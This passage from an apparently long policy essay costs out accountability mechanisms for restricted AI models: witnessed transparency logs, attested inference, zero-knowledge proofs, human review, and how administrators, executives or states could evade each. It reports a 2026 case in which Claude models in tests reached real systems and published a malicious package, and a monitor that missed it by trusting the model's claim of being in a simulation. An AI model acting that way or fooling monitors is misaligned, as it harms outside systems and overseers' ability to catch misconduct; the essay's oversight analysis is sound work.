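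Model weights are also much easier to move than a phone network. The Greek intruders had to run their software inside Vodafone's switches, because that was where the calls were, and this left traces in Vodafone's memory dumps. Every audit in this history took place on systems that the auditors could locate. Someone who copies a model's weights can use them on another computer, where the model's operator has no memory dumps to examine.

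Finally, a wiretap order identifies its target by naming a phone number or a person. In ordinary US criminal cases, the judge must normally have the people named in the order notified within 90 days after the tap ends, but can postpone this. Someone who learns of a tap can challenge it in court. A request to an AI model, by contrast, may name nobody. If an analyst asks for an exploit for a common type of login server, thousands of organisations could become victims, and the model's operator can't tell which of them to warn.

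When an authorisation names a client, as A-117 names the bank, the operator can at least send the client a list of the requests made in its name. The bank could then report any it didn't expect. But if the analyst uses the same authorisation to attack a competitor, the list goes to the bank and the competitor isn't told.

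## What can be built now, and at what cost

An operator could start to meet these requirements with existing products. Ansari's survey, dated September 2026, lists twenty mechanisms, of which six monitor what a model does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits.

### What Ansari means by "deployable"

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
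|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology in production | Fifteen, including account identification, access control, rate limits and signed tool calls |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up | Attested inference, and logs of which parts of a model each request activates |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, and may take five to ten years | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, and a hardware-backed certificate for each response |
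| Speculative | Only an academic idea | Measuring the energy each request uses |

A "deployable" rating applies to the underlying technology, and Ansari warns that it does not certify the complete safeguard. For example, Anthropic signs the reasoning Claude produces during a task, so when a customer's software sends that reasoning back, Anthropic's servers can confirm that it came from Claude. This is enough for a "deployable" rating, although no company yet offers the stronger version that outsiders could check. Similarly, providers can report which region handled a request, but their records show where they sent it, not which machine ran it.

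A deployable mechanism can still fail against some adversaries. Ansari rates nine of the twenty mechanisms adequate against an operator with few resources, only attestation and signing adequate against a moderately capable operator, and none adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

The survey's result for states partly reflects what companies sell. Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs inadequate against a state because no company offers them, although a state could not feasibly forge one. The survey's twenty mechanisms also leave out transparency logs with outside witnesses and monitors on a data centre's cables.

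To check the readiness ratings, an engineer who had not been involved in the paper rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The engineer agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The weighted kappa is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With so few mechanisms, changing one rating would move that figure by about 0.13, and unweighted kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, is only 0.53. Nobody re-rated the judgements about adversaries, and Ansari searched the companies' documents for keywords instead of reading them in full. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to which products existed in May 2026, but weaker evidence of what attacks they would withstand.

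### Newer evidence on attestation and proofs

The near-term rating for attested inference already looks slightly cautious. OpenAI began its pilot in November, and Google Cloud offers virtual machines whose main processor and GPU both support signed attestation.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to running models inside a TEE. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that doing so on an NVIDIA H100 reduced throughput by 4 to 8 per cent. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on a server with eight newer GPUs and well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Both work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they tested only one server, whereas the largest models may need several. They also assumed that the hardware was secure. Computing directly on encrypted data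 would avoid the need to trust the hardware, but *OpenPcc* cites a system that does this at about 0.2 tokens a second, which means well over an hour for a 1,000-token response.

Attestation can still be worthless if nobody checks what it covers. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review from May 2026, found that one service's start-up software gave the operator remote access to the machine. The attestation was valid despite this access because the measurement included that software.

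The R&D rating for zero-knowledge proofs has become outdated faster. *Sable* (2026) compares proof systems by the time they take per model parameter and token. The 2024 system zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and a 2026 system called FlashProve took 0.56, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. Sable is similarly fast but does not yet hide the model's weights.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and a typical exchange is 5,000 tokens long. At FlashProve's speed, one proof would take

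0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 100 × 10⁹ × 5,000 = 280 seconds

Proving ten million exchanges a day would take about 32,000 GPUs running continuously, compared with about 1.7 million at zkLLM's speed. Proving one exchange in a thousand would take only 32. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested FlashProve on shorter texts and longer ones need extra computation. Still, a large operator could probably prove a sample of its exchanges well before Ansari's five to ten years have passed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is already aimed at commercial AI services. It keeps the weights hidden and fixes them when the operator publishes its commitment, before anyone chooses what to check.

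Other checks need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation and later opens a small part of them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. However, each check discloses some of the model's weights, which an operator of a restricted model would want to avoid.

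### What a transparency log costs

Tuscolo, one of the logs that record website certificates, runs on a single server. Its operator, the open-source firm Geomys, spends $10,000 a year on it, including hardware, data-centre space and bandwidth, according to *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* (Valsorda). *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the log needed two processor cores and 300 MB of memory in April 2026.

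Its load has grown sharply since then. On 7 June, Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026) showed 1.9 million new entries in 24 hours. By 1 November, Geomys was recording 14.5 million a day, and the log held 1.47 billion entries on 1.22 TiB of disk. An AI service that logged each of ten million daily invocations would therefore add fewer entries a day than this log did.

Tessera, Google's free software for building such logs, can accept more than 10,000 entries a second on a local disk and 5,000 on Google's cloud, according to Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here*. *Tessera Storage Performance*, from transparency-dev, reports over 1,500 a second on a small virtual machine from Google's free tier. Ten million invocations a day average 116 a second, so even that machine could handle peaks of more than ten times the average.

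Delay matters more than capacity. In the test on the free machine, run near its limit, a new entry took 1.2 seconds on average to enter the tree. The protocol for the 02:10 request waits for two inclusion proofs, so the log would add about 2.4 seconds, plus the time witnesses take to sign. The log would be much slower than CORDE's ledger, but the delay is bearable for a task that takes minutes.

The log would also need to be more reliable than Tuscolo is required to be. Certificate logs must be available 99 per cent of the time, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime in three months. Certificate authorities use another log during an outage. An AI operator would likewise need a second log, which would bring the cost to perhaps $20,000 a year.

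### When an entry is safe from a crash

Computers usually keep new data in memory briefly before saving it to disk. If an AI service answers first and saves the log entry afterwards, a crash in between can destroy the only record of an exploit it has already sent. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured how waiting for the save before answering affects performance.

Beshane's prototype checks each request against a fixed rule, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the record has been saved to disk. Beshane ran 720 tests on an Apple M4 Pro, each with 1,000 measured requests, and varied the prompt size, the number of parallel workers and the way the prototype saved records. These are the results for four workers and 2,048-byte prompts:

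| What the prototype did before answering | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the rule only | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Also signed a receipt, with the record still in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Also saved the record to disk | 16 milliseconds | About 242 |

Adding workers did not raise the last figure, because the prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order. A rate of 242 a second is about twice the average for ten million invocations a day, so demand in a busy hour could exceed it. Tessera avoids this limit by saving entries in batches, which is one reason they take a second or so to enter the tree.

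Building the Merkle tree takes very little computation. The prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and at that rate ten million records a day would take about ten seconds. The tests ran on a single machine with no network. Beshane notes that the design would still need an outside witness to expose split views.

### Ten million invocations a day

Staff time costs far more than storage or AI review. The table assumes that a log entry takes up 500 bytes and the full text of a request and response takes up 20 KB. It also assumes that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, AI review costs 10 cents per million tokens, and staff cost $50 an hour and take ten minutes per case. These prices are illustrative, but staff time would still cost far more if any of them changed by a factor of two or three.

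| Task | Amount per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Running two logs | 5 GB of entries | $20,000 |
| Keeping transcripts for 30 days | 200 GB of text | $1,400 |
| Having software read every transcript | 50 billion tokens | $1.8 million |
| Having people review 0.1 per cent | 10,000 cases, or 1,667 hours | $30 million |
| Getting three one-minute approvals for every invocation | 500,000 hours | $9.1 billion |

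Hashing is cheap, so an operator has no good financial reason to log only some of its invocations. But it has to choose carefully which ones people read, because human review is expensive.

Human approval of each request is impractical, as the last row shows. It would take 62,500 people working eight-hour days, and nobody can judge an exploit request properly in a minute. People should instead approve projects or sessions, as with A-117, and leave software to check each request against the approval. If an average project covered 10,000 invocations, there would be 1,000 new projects a day. If each project had three approvers who spent 20 minutes each, approval would take 1,000 hours of work a day and cost about $18 million a year. Larger projects would be cheaper to approve but would give a dishonest user more opportunity for misuse, so each approval also needs a limit on the number of requests.

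### The search of 481 million transcripts

A search by Anthropic gives an idea of how much reading can be done by software. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

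Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the first search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

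No human team could have read that much. But Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* that the January incident went unnoticed until August. The evidence was in transcripts that Anthropic had not thought to search. It came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outside organisation, which is a good argument for regular outside audits. The delay also shows why retention periods matter. If Anthropic had kept these transcripts for only 30 days, the January text would have been gone by March.

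A model's written reasoning can mislead the software that reads transcripts. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, one type would have missed the case of the malicious package because it accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Misuse of a restricted model would probably be harder to find than internet access, because it is easier to search for a web address than for a bad purpose.

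A small service can afford this two-stage approach even with human readers. If software flagged 1.9 per cent of 5,000 requests a day, people would read about 96 cases. That would take 16 hours of work a day and cost roughly $300,000 a year.

### Three builds against five adversaries

An operator could combine these parts in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

- A witnessed log contains a commitment to each request and response that passes through the normal service, and independent witnesses countersign its tree heads.
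- A gated service adds attestation and outside key holders, so that the model answers only after the request is in the log.
- An inspected service also lets outsiders check and seal the servers and monitor the cables that leave the building.

The table gives what each build could prove against the five adversaries in the running example.

| Adversary | Witnessed log | Gated service | Inspected service |
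|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the analyst's password | When the account was in use, so the firm can spot requests it never sent | Every request also had a valid signature, so a password alone was not enough | Nothing more |
| Analyst who goes beyond A-117 | Which text the analyst sent, if someone kept a copy | The stated target matched A-117 before the model answered | Nothing more |
| Administrator | Nobody changed or deleted an entry after witnesses signed | This copy of the model answered nothing off the log, unless someone broke the software or hardware | Nobody tampered with the sealed servers, and the audited traffic matches the log |
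| Senior executive | Nobody rewrote past entries | No single person's order unlocked this copy, if the hardware was secure | The same as for an administrator, even if the executive controls the building |
| Government that controls the operator | Nobody rewrote entries that witnesses abroad had signed | Key holders abroad agreed to each use of this copy, if the hardware was secure | The declared site kept to the rules for as long as inspectors had access |

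The unlogged 02:40 request would easily get past a witnessed log. A gated service would block it unless the administrator could defeat the software or the hardware. With an inspected service, an auditor who checked all the traffic would find it. None of the three would catch a request to another copy of the model in a different building.

The inspected service gives no extra protection against a dishonest analyst, because better hardware checks cannot reveal what someone does with an exploit. An operator worried mainly about misuse by its customers should therefore spend its money on reviewers and on contacting the clients named in authorisations. The expensive builds make sense when the operator itself is under suspicion.

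They also differ in how soon an operator could have them. The software for a witnessed log is free, and Tessera already supports witnesses, so a competent team could probably build one in a few months. It would be harder to find five witnesses that are in different countries and do not depend on the same company.

A gated service would probably take a year or two to build. Its parts exist separately, but an operator would have to make them work together on a large model. If computing costs one cent per request, a service handling ten million requests a day would spend $36.5 million a year on it, and a 3 per cent loss of throughput would cost about $1.1 million a year. Five key holders with three staff each, at $100,000 a person, would cost another $1.5 million a year.

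Nobody can yet buy a complete inspected service. Inspectors could seal servers now, but the cable monitor that Cankaya and colleagues propose exists only as a software simulation, so any price would be a guess.

### Who would pay, and who would object

An operator could easily pay for its own witnessed log, which would help it answer false accusations and catch employees who alter records. It might still resist, because the log would preserve evidence that regulators and plaintiffs could use, and witnesses would see how many requests the company handled. The operator should not be the only one choosing and paying the witnesses, since they might hesitate to report a client. Several AI companies could pay into a common fund, or a regulator could charge them a fee. Geomys runs Tuscolo for free, but relying on volunteers would be risky for something that AI companies might want to influence.

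A gated service has some commercial appeal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe confidential inference as a way to protect customers' data and the model. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* predicts that AI companies will want it, partly because it makes weights harder to steal. An operator might therefore pay for attestation anyway and pass some of the cost on to approved customers.

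The outside key holders are harder to accept because they could stop a product from working. They would have to approve every software update, which would slow urgent repairs as well as harmful changes. Engineers would also lose some of their tools. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed performance measurements to prevent leaks.

An industry club alone is unlikely to solve this. Ansari argues that attestation needs an independent verifier, which companies cannot provide if they set and check their own rules. A regulator could require one as a condition of offering restricted models, but none of the laws now in force does so.

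Inspecting an AI service mostly benefits people outside the company that runs it, such as foreign governments that fear an attack, so the company has little reason to pay for it voluntarily. Inspectors might learn trade secrets, and the monitoring equipment would be a target for spies. The company might accept these risks if the alternative were a ban on its strongest model or the loss of a large foreign market. If a government runs the model itself, taxpayers would have to pay for inspections, and the government would probably agree to them only if its rivals accepted the same ones.
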